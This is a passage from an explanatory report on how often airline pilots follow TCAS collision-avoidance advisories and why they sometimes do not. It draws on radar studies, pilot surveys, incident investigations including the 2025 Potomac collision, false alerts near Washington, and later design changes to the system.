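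| Measurement | RAs covered | Test for following | Followed | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuchar and Drumm | Climb, around Boston | Response within 5 seconds, reaching 1,500 ft/min | 13% | 24% |
| Londner and Moss | Climb and descend, United States | 400 ft/min in the right direction within 15 seconds | 56% | Not reported |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method A | All scorable types, Europe | Required speed at 8 seconds | 38% | 34% |
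| The same, Method A | As above | Required speed at 12 seconds | 55% | 17% |
| The same, Method B | Climb, descend and level-off, Europe | Speed achievable by 8 seconds | 55% | 1% |
| The same, Method B | As above | Speed achievable by 12 seconds | 54% | 1% |

Anyone quoting a compliance rate needs to state the test for compliance, the time allowed and the types of resolution advisory (RA) included. Within a single set of recordings, the rate of responses opposite to the advisory ranges from 1% to 34%. Pilots may do better in simulators. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports full compliance in 68% of simulator runs.

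There seems to be no newer public measurement on this scale. The online summary *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, last modified in March 2025, still relies on the EUROCONTROL recordings and lists no later study. The recordings were made before the first edition came out in October 2020, so they can't show whether its publicity changed how crews respond.

### Whether following the RA increased the distance

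Michalski and Drozdowski also compared crews' responses with the vertical miss distance. They selected encounters in which an aircraft received only one RA and the two aircraft passed within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 ft vertically. The averages below have the number of cases in brackets.

| RA and scoring method | Followed | Weak response | No response | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
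| Climb, Method A | 643 ft (1) | 331 ft (11), weak or none | | 268 ft (8) |
| Climb, Method B | 625 ft (2) | No cases | 297 ft (17) | 129 ft (1) |
| Descend, Method A | 407 ft (4) | 295 ft (12), weak or none | | 60 ft (2) |
| Descend, Method B | 393 ft (5) | 336 ft (3) | 250 ft (9) | 69 ft (1) |

Crews that followed their RAs passed farther from the other aircraft on average, and by both methods those that went the wrong way came closest. The smallest distance was 24 ft, after a climb RA that the crew did not follow. The researchers' conclusion that these data "confirmed" the safety benefit is too strong. The comparison includes at most seven followed RAs, the 643 ft "average" is a single encounter, and the researchers did not estimate how far apart the aircraft would have passed without TCAS.

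Average separation can be a misleading measure of whether following an advisory was safer. When TCAS told crews to stop a climb, those whose response was classed as opposite under Method A passed 872 ft from the other aircraft on average, compared with 615 ft for those who complied. But many of these aircraft were about to level off 1,000 ft apart anyway, as their controllers had planned, and the closest point could come long after the RA.

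Londner and Moss provide better evidence. In their much larger sample, excluding parallel approaches, crews that responded tended to pass farther from the other aircraft vertically but not horizontally. RAs call only for vertical maneuvers, so one would expect this pattern if the responses themselves increased the distance. If crews had instead complied more often in encounters that were already safer, one might expect the horizontal distances to differ too.

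Average compliance can still overstate the protection that RAs provide. Londner and Moss applied their response rates to almost four million simulated encounters, many of them on course for a near-collision. Pilots tended to be less likely to respond in the encounters with the highest collision risk, so the calculated risk was higher when each encounter had its own response rate than when all climb and descend RAs shared the average.

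### Flights that could not receive an RA

Compliance rates leave out crews whose equipment could not give them an RA. To find such flights, Michalski and Drozdowski examined 14 days of transponder reports from 122,068 airline flights over the same part of Europe. On 696 of those flights (0.6%), the aircraft reported TA-only mode for at least five minutes at or above about 10,000 ft. They excluded shorter periods and lower altitudes because crews often select the mode for parallel approaches, so the share of flights that use it at some point is probably higher.

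These periods were mostly short, averaging 17 minutes, and added up to about 192 hours, or 0.1% of all the flying time. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that crews selected the mode by mistake in most cases. Of the 414 aircraft involved, 291 reported the mode on only one day. A few did so on as many as ten days, which points to a technical fault that their crews probably did not know about.

Another 1,715 flights, or 1.4%, reported for more than five minutes that TCAS was not operating. The system could have been broken, switched off or not installed. Airlines may legally fly with it out of service for up to ten days in most of Europe and three days in Germany. Fourteen aircraft reported on every day of the two weeks that it was not operating.

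## Why pilots do not follow advisories

Pilots who admit that they did not follow a resolution advisory (RA) most often say that they could see the other aircraft, according to a survey that EUROCONTROL ran with IATA and published in 2017. Surveys can collect pilots' reasons, which radar cannot show, but they miss failures that pilots did not notice or are unwilling to admit.

The EUROCONTROL study that contains the survey divides a crew's response into four steps, any of which can fail. The crew must notice the RA, understand it, decide to follow it and then fly it correctly. Another alarm may distract the pilots from the RA, or they may misread the instrument. They may understand the RA but reject it, for example because a controller has ordered the opposite. A crew that means to obey may react late or climb too gently. These failures can look the same on radar. If an aircraft stays level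 after "Climb, climb", its crew may have missed the RA or chosen to ignore it.

### The 2017 survey

Earlier estimates of the share of RAs that pilots did not follow ranged from 1% to 35%. IATA obtained the lowest figure, for Europe, by searching databases for keywords. The highest came from 2011 data on cruising flights and included every kind of failure, even RAs flown at the wrong vertical speed.

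EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed pilots through a voluntary, anonymous online questionnaire covering the previous five years. Of the 3,800 pilots who replied, from at least 90 countries, 1,387 had received a resolution advisory (RA) in that time. The next question was whether they had been in a situation where it was "not possible" to follow an RA or where one was "not precisely followed". Of the 1,321 who answered, 194 (14.7%) said yes.

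Only 139 of those 194 pilots said how many times this had happened. EUROCONTROL assumed that the others would have answered in the same proportions, and estimated that pilots had not followed 229 of at least 2,048 RAs, or about 11%. In a leaflet about the survey, EUROCONTROL mistakenly gave the share of pilots, 15%, as the share of RAs that were not followed.

The survey received 131 answers about the reason:

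| Reason for not following the RA | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the other aircraft, or avoided it by sight | 59 | 45.0% |
| RA ended before the crew could respond | 20 | 15.2% |
| Close to the ground | 14 | 10.7% |
| Did not trust the RA | 6 | 4.6% |
| Parallel or closely spaced runways | 6 | 4.6% |
| Contrary instruction from air traffic control (ATC) | 5 | 3.8% |
| Heard or saw that the other pilot was responding | 4 | 3.0% |
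| Pilot flying responded late or incorrectly | 3 | 2.3% |
| Ten other reasons | 14 | 10.7% |

EUROCONTROL also states that sight accounts for "more than 70%" of the cases in which pilots had no valid reason for not following an RA. It calculated this figure after excluding 50 of the 131 answers as possibly valid. Eighteen of those fit ICAO's exception for danger to the aircraft, because they concerned the ground, other alerts or the aircraft's performance. The other 32 concerned RAs that were too short, parallel approaches, and RAs that the pilot did not trust. Of the remaining 81 answers, 59 (72.8%) were about sight.

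Distrust probably doesn't belong among the valid reasons, because the rule does not let pilots ignore an RA merely because it seems wrong to them. With those six answers put back, the share falls to 68%. However, some of the 59 pilots may have acted within their rules, since American guidance lets a crew rely on sight in some cases. The published results don't show where these pilots flew. Sight is by far the most common reason by any of these counts.

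Pilots were much more likely not to follow RAs close to the ground. They had not followed about a third of the RAs they described below 3,000 ft, but only 7% of those above 20,000 ft. RAs below 3,000 ft made up 46% of those not followed and about 13% of those followed. In 32 of these low-altitude cases, pilots did not follow the RA because they could see the other aircraft, and in 12 because they were close to the ground. RAs that ended too soon to follow were spread evenly over all altitudes.

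### What pilots cannot report

Roughly three quarters of the 131 answers describe a decision not to follow the RA. Only two pilots said they had not noticed it, and nobody reported misreading the display. But pilots who never noticed an RA cannot report it, and those who misread one may believe they complied. EUROCONTROL mentions many cases in which pilots misunderstood the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", since replaced in version 7.1, and climbed or descended faster when they should have reduced their vertical speed.

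Weak responses are probably missing from the survey for the same reason. In European radar data, they far outnumbered cases of no response, but in the survey, 46% of the pilots who had not followed an RA said they had made no manoeuvre and 35% said they had flown at less than the required rate. Many pilots who climbed too gently probably remember the event as an RA they followed. That would help explain why the survey's figure is only 11%, when the radar study's is nearly half.

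It may also explain a disagreement over whether the type of RA matters. EUROCONTROL concluded from the survey that it did not affect whether pilots followed the RA, because "Climb" commands made up 34% of both the followed and the unfollowed RAs. In the radar data, crews followed climb commands much less often than level-off commands. The radar data are better evidence here, because the difference lies largely in how strongly crews responded.

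Some pilots may also not have reported their actions, because doing so often meant describing a breach of international rules and company procedures. EUROCONTROL accepts that the true numbers may therefore be higher. First officers submitted 47% of the reports of unfollowed RAs and 41% of the reports of followed ones. EUROCONTROL suggests that junior pilots may be more willing to report someone else's actions, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

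### Trusting one's eyes

A pilot can see the right aircraft and still misjudge its height, as happened in one case in EUROCONTROL's study. An Avro RJ100, a regional jet, was approaching to land as an ultralight crossed its path. The controller pointed out the ultralight, and the jet's crew reported it in sight. When TCAS commanded "Climb, climb", the pilot thought the ultralight was already higher than the jet and descended to pass beneath it. The ultralight was actually 200 ft lower than the jet. TCAS reversed its command when the two aircraft were at the same height, and they passed about 425 ft apart horizontally and 200 ft vertically.

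A Fokker 100 airliner descending to land near Bern airport in May 2012 also came within 0.7 nautical miles horizontally and 75 ft vertically of a helicopter while the crews had each other in sight, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Airprox Serious incident Fokker 100 HB-JVH, Thursday 24 May 2012*. Both crews had received early warnings about the traffic. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board (SAIB) attributed the conflict to the Fokker crew, who followed neither their first RA nor a revised one, according to a summary of its *Final Report No. 2220, serious incident (AIRPROX), F100 and E45, Bern Switzerland* (2014). The Aviation Safety Network entry adds that the investigators named the limits of "see and avoid" as the systemic cause.

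Pilots may also have several reasons at once, which a list of single reasons doesn't show. In another of EUROCONTROL's cases, a CRJ200 regional jet had broken off its landing while an Airbus A320 was taking off from the same runway. TCAS told the Airbus to climb and the CRJ to descend. The CRJ's pilot stayed level and turned, partly to keep the Airbus in sight and partly because a descent would have brought the jet close to terrain. The two aircraft passed 0.17 nautical miles apart horizontally and 260 ft apart vertically. EUROCONTROL files the case under flight conditions, but the pilot also considered it safer to disregard the RA because the Airbus was in view.

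### An alarm as one piece of evidence

TCAS assumes that the pilot will carry out the command. Lee and Wolpert instead modelled pilots who treat the RA as one piece of information among several. In interviews, pilots had described three priorities: avoiding a collision, staying on course, and obeying TCAS, which mattered most when they were unsure. The model turns these priorities into a score for each vertical speed *v* that a pilot might choose:

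score = A × log(*d* + δ) − B × |*v* − current speed| − C × |*v* − commanded speed|

*d* is the smallest distance between the aircraft during the encounter, and δ is a small constant. Because of the logarithm, an extra 100 ft matters much more when the aircraft would pass close together than when they would pass far apart. A, B and C are the weights of the three priorities, with A the largest and C the smallest.

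If an aircraft is level and TCAS commands a climb of 25 ft per second, staying level lowers the pilot's score by 25 × C for disobeying, while obeying lowers it by 25 × B for leaving the planned path. Since B is larger than C, a pilot who thinks the aircraft will pass safely anyway scores higher by staying level. The pilot climbs only if the expected gain in distance outweighs the difference. A climb weaker than the command may score highest, because each further increase in distance adds less to the score. This resembles the weak responses seen on radar, although Lee and Wolpert did not fit their model to such data.

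Each pilot also has to guess what the other will do. The simplest pilot in the model picks a vertical speed at random, usually near the commanded one. A more sophisticated pilot chooses the best reply to that behaviour. The pilots in the simulations reason one step further, each assuming that the other has chosen that best reply. To pick a speed, each pilot tries five random vertical speeds, tests them against ten possible versions of the encounter and takes the one with the best average score.

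Lee and Wolpert conclude that a high rate of false alarms need not be harmful, but becomes so when it leads pilots, given what they value, to behave in ways that make the whole system less safe. An unnecessary RA does little harm if the crew follows it and returns to its clearance. But crews may learn to expect unnecessary RAs and then disregard a necessary one. On this view, designers could either reduce the number of unnecessary alerts or change how pilots weigh them.

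The argument is convincing, but the simulations add little evidence for it. Lee and Wolpert chose the weights by hand and warn that the model is simplified and uncalibrated. In their results, separation worsened more when the pilots' own observations became less accurate than when the TCAS sensors did. But the simulated pilots start with implausibly good eyesight. They can see aircraft behind them, and they typically misjudge height by 20 ft, whereas the RJ100's pilot was wrong by more than 200 ft.

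The survey fits the general idea better than its six answers about distrust might suggest. In the model, a pilot can consider TCAS reliable and still disregard a particular RA because what they see suggests there is no danger. Such a pilot would have chosen sight as the reason in the survey.

### Going back to the controller near Bern

SAIB's *Final Report no. 2165* describes another crew in the same area who began to follow an RA on 10 June 2011, a year before the Fokker incident, but abandoned it when a controller ordered the opposite. A Germanwings Airbus A319 was descending towards Stuttgart while a Raytheon 390, a small business jet operated by Hahn Air, was climbing towards it on an almost opposite track. A controller in Geneva had entered 28,000 ft into the computer as the Airbus's cleared level but had said 25,000 ft on the radio. None of the five controllers involved noticed the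 difference.

The Airbus crew received a TCAS advisory to keep descending, and two seconds later the Raytheon crew received one to climb. Both crews complied, even though a controller had just told the Airbus crew to level off at 27,000 ft. The Raytheon was already climbing and needed only to climb slightly faster.

The Raytheon's controller was not expecting the Airbus, which appeared on the radar screen only when the ground system raised an alert. The Airbus was still higher, so the controller told the Raytheon's crew, twice in one call, to descend immediately to 26,000 ft. The crew read this back without mentioning their TCAS advisory to climb, and began to descend 14 seconds after receiving that advisory. The controller then ordered a turn, and the crew again read the instruction back without mentioning TCAS.

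The controller now guessed that TCAS was active and told the crew to follow it. The crew replied that they were following it and had the traffic in sight, but continued to descend. By the time the RAs changed direction, the Raytheon had been descending against its "Climb" command for 18 seconds. The aircraft passed 0.6 nautical miles apart, with a vertical gap of 50 ft according to the radar and 130 ft according to the Airbus's TCAS computer.

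These pilots knew the rule unusually well. Both were qualified captains, one with more than 8,000 flying hours and the other with more than 11,000, and both were managers responsible for the airline's operations manual. Under the manual, pilots had to follow an RA over a conflicting ATC instruction and never manoeuvre against it. The manual also included an extract from a EUROCONTROL bulletin about the Überlingen collision. Both pilots had flown TCAS scenarios in the simulator in 2009 and had completed a course with TCAS training ten weeks before the incident.

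SAIB attributed the crew's choice to ineffective training and too little familiarity with using TCAS. It rejected surprise as an excuse, because the required responses are kept simple so that pilots can perform them when surprised. The online summary *TCAS RA Survey* incorrectly says that the investigation could not explain the choice.

Other details support SAIB's view. The pilots switched off the autopilot at the traffic advisory, when they should only have prepared for an RA. They also said they had started a turn based on the TCAS display, which is not part of the procedure, although radar showed no such turn. But SAIB may have dismissed surprise too easily. The 2009 exercises simulated a traffic conflict after take-off, and SAIB does not mention that they included a contrary order from a controller. The crew may have learned to respond to an RA without practising how to ignore a controller's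 urgent order.

EUROCONTROL classifies the case as a decision to follow ATC, the same step at which the RJ100's pilot failed, but the two decisions were very different. The RJ100's pilot could see the traffic and had a plan for avoiding it. The Raytheon's crew abandoned a manoeuvre they were already flying and obeyed the controller within seconds, and the recorded exchanges contain no sign that they compared the two commands.

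### Which causes a stricter rule could change

A stricter rule can influence a pilot who knows what the RA requires and is deciding whether to comply. In Lee and Wolpert's formula, it would increase C, the cost of departing from the command. If C exceeded B, the pilot would follow even an RA that seemed unnecessary.

| Cause | Answers in the survey | What a stricter rule could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sight, distrust, or knowing that the other pilot was responding | 69 | Persuade pilots to follow the RA anyway |
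| Contrary ATC instruction | 5 | Little, because the rule already gives the RA priority |
| Ground, other alerts or performance limits | 18 | Nothing useful, because safety may require an exception |
| Parallel or closely spaced runways | 6 | Require RAs to stay on and crews to follow them, at the cost of more abandoned landings |
| RA too short | 20 | Nothing |
| RA not detected, or flown late or incorrectly | 6 | Nothing directly |

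The other seven answers do not fit well into these groups. Two came from pilots whose training had not covered that type of RA. A rule also does little to help a pilot who does not understand why a command is safe. In another of EUROCONTROL's cases, TCAS commanded a Boeing 777 to descend through the height of a business jet climbing from below. The captain feared that this would bring the aircraft closer together, and the crew did not respond even when TCAS commanded a faster descent. The aircraft passed 0.5 nautical miles apart horizontally and 100 to 200 ft apart vertically. Such a captain might believe that the rule's exception for danger applies, so the remedy is to explain to pilots how these crossing RAs work.

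EUROCONTROL's experts expected training and enforcement of the procedure to help little overall against the 22 kinds of failure they had listed. They gave this measure 12 points, in the lowest of four bands, and gave an autopilot that flies the RA 49, in the highest. But the scoring gives every kind of failure the same weight, however often it occurs, so it undervalues a measure that works mainly against the most common one. EUROCONTROL still concluded that training and reminders could be effective against pilots refusing an RA because of what they see.

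Sight of the other aircraft, distrust of the advisory and the other pilot's response account for just over half of the reasons given in the survey, so a stricter or better-enforced rule could prevent many deliberate refusals. It would do much less to prevent the weak responses that make up most of the failures recorded on radar, because those pilots probably believe they are already obeying.

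## When the advisory is wrong, false or missing

The duty to follow a resolution advisory (RA) also covers mistaken advisories. A pilot may have seen the traffic, or may have heard on the radio that the other aircraft is about to level off, while TCAS II has neither piece of information. If the system then commands a manoeuvre towards that aircraft, a crew that obeys may cause a collision.

The Boeing crew's response over Überlingen is the hardest case for defenders of the rule. The captain promptly followed the advisory to descend, as the rule now requires, and 71 people died in the collision. If he had ignored the advisory and stayed at 36,000 ft, the Tupolev would have passed underneath.

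But the captain had to choose without knowing what the Tupolev would do:

| | Tupolev climbs as commanded | Tupolev climbs too gently or stays level | Tupolev descends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing descends | Widest gap | Enough room | Collision |
| Boeing stays level | Enough room | Little or no room | Enough room |

Ignoring an RA helps only if the other crew moves opposite to its own RA. In the European radar data, weak responses were about six times as common as movement against the RA. The Boeing's crew might have guessed from the controller's order that the Tupolev would descend. That would be a poor guess under today's rule, because a crew must disregard such an order when its own RA sounds.

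### Right on average

Engineers measure the protection TCAS gives by the risk ratio, the collision risk with the system divided by the risk without it. TCAS fails to prevent some of the remaining collisions and induces others, meaning that the aircraft would have missed each other if it had not intervened. Überlingen was an induced collision, although it also depended on one crew flying against its RA.

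risk ratio = (unresolved collisions + induced collisions) ÷ collisions without TCAS

The 2002 European modelling, which put the remaining risk at about a fifth, corresponds to a ratio of 0.2. To see what that could mean for a pilot, suppose that 1,000 encounters would end in collision without TCAS. The system fails to resolve 150 of them and induces 50 collisions in encounters that would have been safe:

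(150 + 50) ÷ 1,000 = 0.2

With this invented split, RAs prevent 850 collisions and cause 50, a ratio of 17 to 1. Pilots who ignored RAs at random would, on average, allow 17 collisions for each one they avoided. To do better than always obeying, a pilot would need evidence at least 17 times as likely to appear before a harmful RA as before one that prevents a collision.

Seeing the other aircraft can feel like evidence of that quality. The pilots of the business jet and the RJ100 described earlier both had the right aircraft in view, and both lost separation by acting on what they saw. Such cases are overrepresented in incident files, since a pilot who looks, refuses the RA and passes safely has little reason to report it. Even so, nobody has shown that pilots can tell which RAs are harmful. The many unnecessary American RAs that Londner and Moss mention do little to support the objection,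 since following one usually means only a deviation of a few hundred feet and some disruption.

The risk ratio also depends on how the pilot responds. Analysts calculate it by simulating large numbers of encounters, using a standard pilot defined by ICAO whose reactions match the assumptions in the TCAS logic. Real crews often fall short of that standard. *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from Europe's air traffic research programme, SESAR, finds that this reduces the safety benefit of TCAS II.

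If a crew does not respond at all and the other aircraft has no TCAS II, the RA changes nothing and the risk ratio is 1 by definition. Suppose that crews responding as designed have a ratio of 0.2, that 55% of crews do so, and that the rest do nothing:

0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.56

More than half of the original risk would remain. This overstates the risk for the European crews, because most of their failures were weak responses that gained some height. A slow or weak response should have a ratio between 0.2 and 1, depending on how much of the gap it achieves before the aircraft pass. But the simple average also understates the risk by ignoring pilots' tendency to respond less in the most dangerous encounters. A manoeuvre against the RA can push the ratio above 1.

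At least on these figures, failing to follow RAs removes much more protection than induced collisions do. A pilot therefore needs unusually good evidence to justify refusing an RA, although the figures don't prove that any particular RA is correct.

### No advisory over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines CRJ700 regional jet, flying as American Airlines flight 5342, collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter while approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said in its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), that the jet's TCAS had worked as designed and had given the crew one traffic advisory (TA) and no RA.

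| Seconds to collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 | A conflict alert begins in the control tower |
| 20 | The jet's crew hears "Traffic, traffic" at 448 ft above the ground; the controller asks the helicopter's crew whether they have the jet in sight |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a transmission from the helicopter blocks most of the instruction |
| 15 | The helicopter's instructor pilot reports an aircraft in sight and asks to keep clear of it visually |
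| 1 | The jet's pilot pulls up sharply |

When the traffic advisory sounded, the jet and the helicopter were about 1 nautical mile apart and closing at about 200 knots. The jet's pilots did not mention the alert or discuss looking for the traffic. They were hand-flying a turn at night towards a runway the controller had offered them a few minutes earlier, and the helicopter was hard to pick out against the city lights. The NTSB concluded that the pilots saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

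TCAS II could not issue a resolution advisory (RA) to the crew of PSA Airlines Flight 5342 before its midair collision because the jet was at about half the system's 900 ft minimum altitude for RAs in a descent. The designers accepted this gap to limit nuisance alerts, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board (Wagner, 2026).

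PSA had adopted the FAA's ban on manoeuvring in response to a TA alone, according to a second NTSB presentation (2026). The ban makes sense at higher altitudes, where an RA follows if the threat grows. Below 900 ft, no RA follows, and a crew hears the same "Traffic, traffic" whether the other aircraft is harmless or on a collision course. The NTSB found that without an RA, the PSA crew did not know how severe the conflict was.

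The helicopter had no built-in collision-avoidance equipment. Its crew carried tablets with an application that could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision. However, Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets when flying low on these routes, and nobody could have heard the alert over the noise. The instructor pilot had first reported the jet in sight nearly two minutes before the collision, when it was 6.5 nautical miles away. It was then one of five aeroplanes approaching in the dark.

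The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, the agency's failure to review the route, and the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to separate themselves by sight. It did not treat the missing RA as a main cause, and listed the limits of the alerting equipment as a contributing factor. A helicopter at the route's maximum height could pass no more than 75 ft below an aeroplane landing on that runway, according to AIN's *Task Group* (2026), a news report on a National Academies review of the airspace. The altimeter check that crews make on the ground allows an error of up to 75 ft.

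Wagner's team also simulated the accident with newer equipment. ACAS Xa, the airliner version of the successor to TCAS II, gave the jet's crew a TA eight seconds earlier. It has the same RA floor as TCAS II, but when the team lowered that floor to 300 ft, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version still in development, reduced the risk by more than half even with the jet's equipment unchanged.

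These gains are large, but they come from a single set of circumstances and don't show how many unwanted RAs a 300 ft floor would produce on ordinary approaches. The benefit also depends on crews abandoning a landing when told to climb. American crews on parallel approaches have rarely done so, and a lower floor might produce more such RAs.

### What the investigators asked for, and what Congress agreed

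The NTSB made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. On collision avoidance, it asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft and as a retrofit on existing aircraft that must carry TCAS. It also asked the FAA to study a lower RA floor and to require one only if it proved safe. It recommended requiring ACAS Xr on helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports.

The NTSB also wanted TAs to contain more information. A spoken alert could include where to look, and the symbol on the display could show which way the other aircraft was heading. The jet's crew might have spotted the helicopter sooner with that information, though they would still have had to find it by eye.

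The NTSB also recommended requiring ADS-B receivers, with a traffic display and audible alerts, wherever the rules require ADS-B transmitters. In this system, aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived positions at least once a second. American rules require most aircraft in busy airspace to transmit these broadcasts (ADS-B Out) but not to receive them (ADS-B In). The helicopter was not transmitting ADS-B that night because its transponder had been set up incorrectly when it was installed. This made no difference to the jet's crew, who had no receiver. TCAS detected the helicopter through its ordinary transponder replies.

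Congress has made the most progress on ADS-B. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed the ALERT Act in April 2026. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) describes a compromise that congressional leaders announced on 7 December 2026. The compromise would require aircraft that must have ADS-B Out to also have ADS-B In by 31 December 2031. It would also require the FAA to review helicopter routes nationwide and draw up a plan for advancing ACAS X.

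The compromise also narrows an exemption that let military aircraft fly without transmitting their positions. Routine and proficiency flights would no longer qualify, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). Scripps News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported the same day that Congress was ready to vote on the agreed text, which was not yet law.

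If the bill passes, pilots will know more about the traffic around them, but ADS-B In does not by itself give them a resolution advisory to follow. Congress would be asking for a plan for ACAS X, whereas the NTSB wanted a requirement. A crew descending through 448 ft could get better warnings but still receive no instruction on how to avoid the other aircraft.

The FAA acted faster on the helicopter route. In March 2025 it removed the section near the airport from its charts, and it restricted the use of certain runways during helicopter operations. Other problems remained in November 2026. AIN reported that the National Academies committee found controllers had assigned no altitudes to helicopters near the airport during four days of recent operations. The FAA had also put "should" before every altitude on the helicopter chart, which makes the altitudes optional in the agency's usage, but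 its agreement with the Army still treated them as binding.

### Advisories with no aircraft

On 1 March 2025, a month after the collision, airliners approaching the same airport received alerts about aircraft that did not exist. At least 12 crews reported alerts between 6 and 10 a.m., according to a review of radio recordings in CBS News' *Flights to Reagan National Airport in D.C. received false collision alerts*. Three flights broke off their landings.

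*Planes receive mysterious false midair collision alerts near Reagan National Airport* (Muntean, 2025) describes a crew that was between 1,200 and 1,000 ft when it received a TCAS instruction to evade a target that appeared to be descending rapidly. "We had to dive a little bit," a pilot told the controller. Another crew saw a target on the display 600 ft above them but nothing outside. The controller warned an arriving flight that this had been happening all morning and that nobody had seen anything "except for on the TCAS".

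These reports do not show whether the three crews that went around had followed their RAs first. A go-around is a climb, and some of the false RAs were instructions to descend. If one of those RAs had been genuine, climbing while it was still active could have taken the aircraft towards the traffic.

A false "Descend" command this low is itself dangerous. A normal approach descends at roughly 700 ft per minute, and the command calls for 1,500. At that rate, an aircraft at 1,200 ft reaches 900 ft, where all RAs stop, in 12 seconds. Flight 5342 received no RA because of this floor, but the floor also limits how far an aircraft can descend while following a false one. If the FAA lowers the floor, it will have a good reason to keep the higher limit for descend commands.

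The authorities traced the alerts to counter-drone equipment but disagreed about who was responsible. At a Senate hearing on 27 March, Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by improperly testing such equipment. FlightGlobal reported that Chris Rocheleau, the acting head of the FAA, confirmed this. The Secret Service told FLYING magazine that it had not tested any drone system in the Washington area on 1 March (*Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*).

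U.S. Representatives Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson gave the most detail in a letter of 14 April (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Citing an FAA briefing, they wrote that the incidents had involved ten false RAs and three go-arounds, and that the FAA had traced them to a Secret Service system at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system within agreed limits, but concluded that the Secret Service had gone outside those limits and had not told the FAA it was switching the system on.

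The Secret Service's denial may not completely contradict the FAA's finding. The agency denied *testing*, and Larsen and Thompson asked whether it had been running a test or responding to a possible drone threat. The Department of Homeland Security, its parent department, had opened an internal investigation by then.

### How long pilots keep believing

In *Safety vs. Security* (2019), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues exposed 30 airline pilots to repeated false TCAS alerts in a simulator. Each pilot flew a half-hour trip between two airports, with an experimenter in a limited role as copilot. The pilots knew that the study concerned interference with aircraft systems, but not which system would be affected or when.

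Most of the 30 pilots put up with several RAs before changing the system's mode, and 26 eventually switched it to TA-only or standby. Those who first chose TA-only did so after an average of 4.5 RAs. Fifteen pilots stayed in that mode, and 11 ended on standby, which also removes the TAs. Nine of those 11 chose TA-only first and switched to standby after a few more TAs. The other two went straight to standby, one after three RAs and the other after six.

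The pilots complained about the distraction and the work of responding to the alerts, which suggests that most complied at first. But the counts of when they changed the setting don't measure how well they flew each RA, so the counts aren't comparable with the radar results.

Four pilots left RAs on. One did not know that TA-only mode existed. The other three suspected the alerts were false but kept following them because they thought losing the protection was too risky. Asked afterwards, 22 of the 30 pilots said they would not trust the system later in the flight.

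The same pilots stopped obeying a false ground-proximity warning much sooner. Twenty of them abandoned their first approach when the warning sounded, many calling the response automatic. On the second approach, 11 of those 20 switched the warning off and eight landed regardless. By then they were sure of their position and could check the warning against it. They had no comparable way to check whether an unseen aircraft was there, which may be why they followed TCAS advisories for longer.

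Real crews might wait even longer before turning the system down. These pilots expected interference, flew without a proper second pilot and used a simulator built from two gaming computers, although all 30 said they would act the same way in a real aircraft. Still, turning the system down after four or five RAs in half an hour is not unreasonable. Airline pilots normally go years between RAs, so several on one short flight are strong evidence of a fault. The European rule lets crews leave the normal mode when equipment fails.

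### Telling a false advisory from a true one

The first false RA is a different problem, because the crew has about five seconds to respond and almost nothing to test it with.

Pilots can check an advisory by looking outside, but seeing no aircraft is weak evidence at night, in cloud or against city lights. In March 2025 several crews reported seeing no aircraft, and there were none. But the pilots of flight 5342 did not see the helicopter until one second before the collision.

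A strange-looking target on the display may be a real aircraft descending rapidly towards another one, which is when an RA is most needed. The controller may be able to say that radar shows nothing there, as one told a PSA crew that morning, but the exchange will probably use up the time the crew has to respond. If earlier crews have had false alerts, the next alert is more likely to be false, but it is still unsafe to ignore because real aircraft may also be nearby, as they were at this busy airport.

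A crew usually can't tell in time whether an RA is false, so the rule requires it to act as if the threat were real. Suspicion that an RA is false is not one of the exceptions. Following a false RA may lead to a go-around, a conflict with other traffic or an injury in the cabin, while ignoring a true one may lead to a collision. If the expected harm from ignoring a true RA is 1,000 times the harm from following a false one, a crew should comply unless it is more than 99.9% sure that the RA is false.

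A crew might reach that level of confidence after several false RAs, but there is little guidance on what to do then. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) describes what pilots should do when the system behaves abnormally as "less well-defined" than the normal response. The FAA already lets airlines allow TA-only mode at airports where they have found that unwanted RAs are likely. An airline that hears of false RAs like those on the morning of 1 March could use that permission to tell its arriving crews which mode to select, so that each crew doesn't have to decide on final approach.

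## Clearer commands and automatic responses

The most common command in version 7.0 of TCAS II, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", made up as much as two thirds of all resolution advisories (RAs). It meant "climb or descend more slowly", but EUROCONTROL found many cases in which pilots climbed or descended faster instead. These pilots were trying to obey, so a stricter rule would not have helped them. Designers changed the command and how TCAS II responds when a crew does not follow an RA. Airbus also let the autopilot fly the response to an RA.

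### From "adjust" to "level off"

The old command could mean reducing vertical speed to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 ft per minute, and only the instrument showed which. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) explains that the designers had wanted aircraft to continue towards their cleared level while climbing or descending slowly enough to avoid the traffic.

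Even pilots who flew the command exactly could go through that level. Suppose an aircraft is 200 ft below its cleared level when TCAS II limits its climb to 1,000 ft per minute. If the RA lasts 25 seconds, which is about average, the aircraft can climb 417 ft and end up 217 ft too high, which can set off an RA in an aircraft above.

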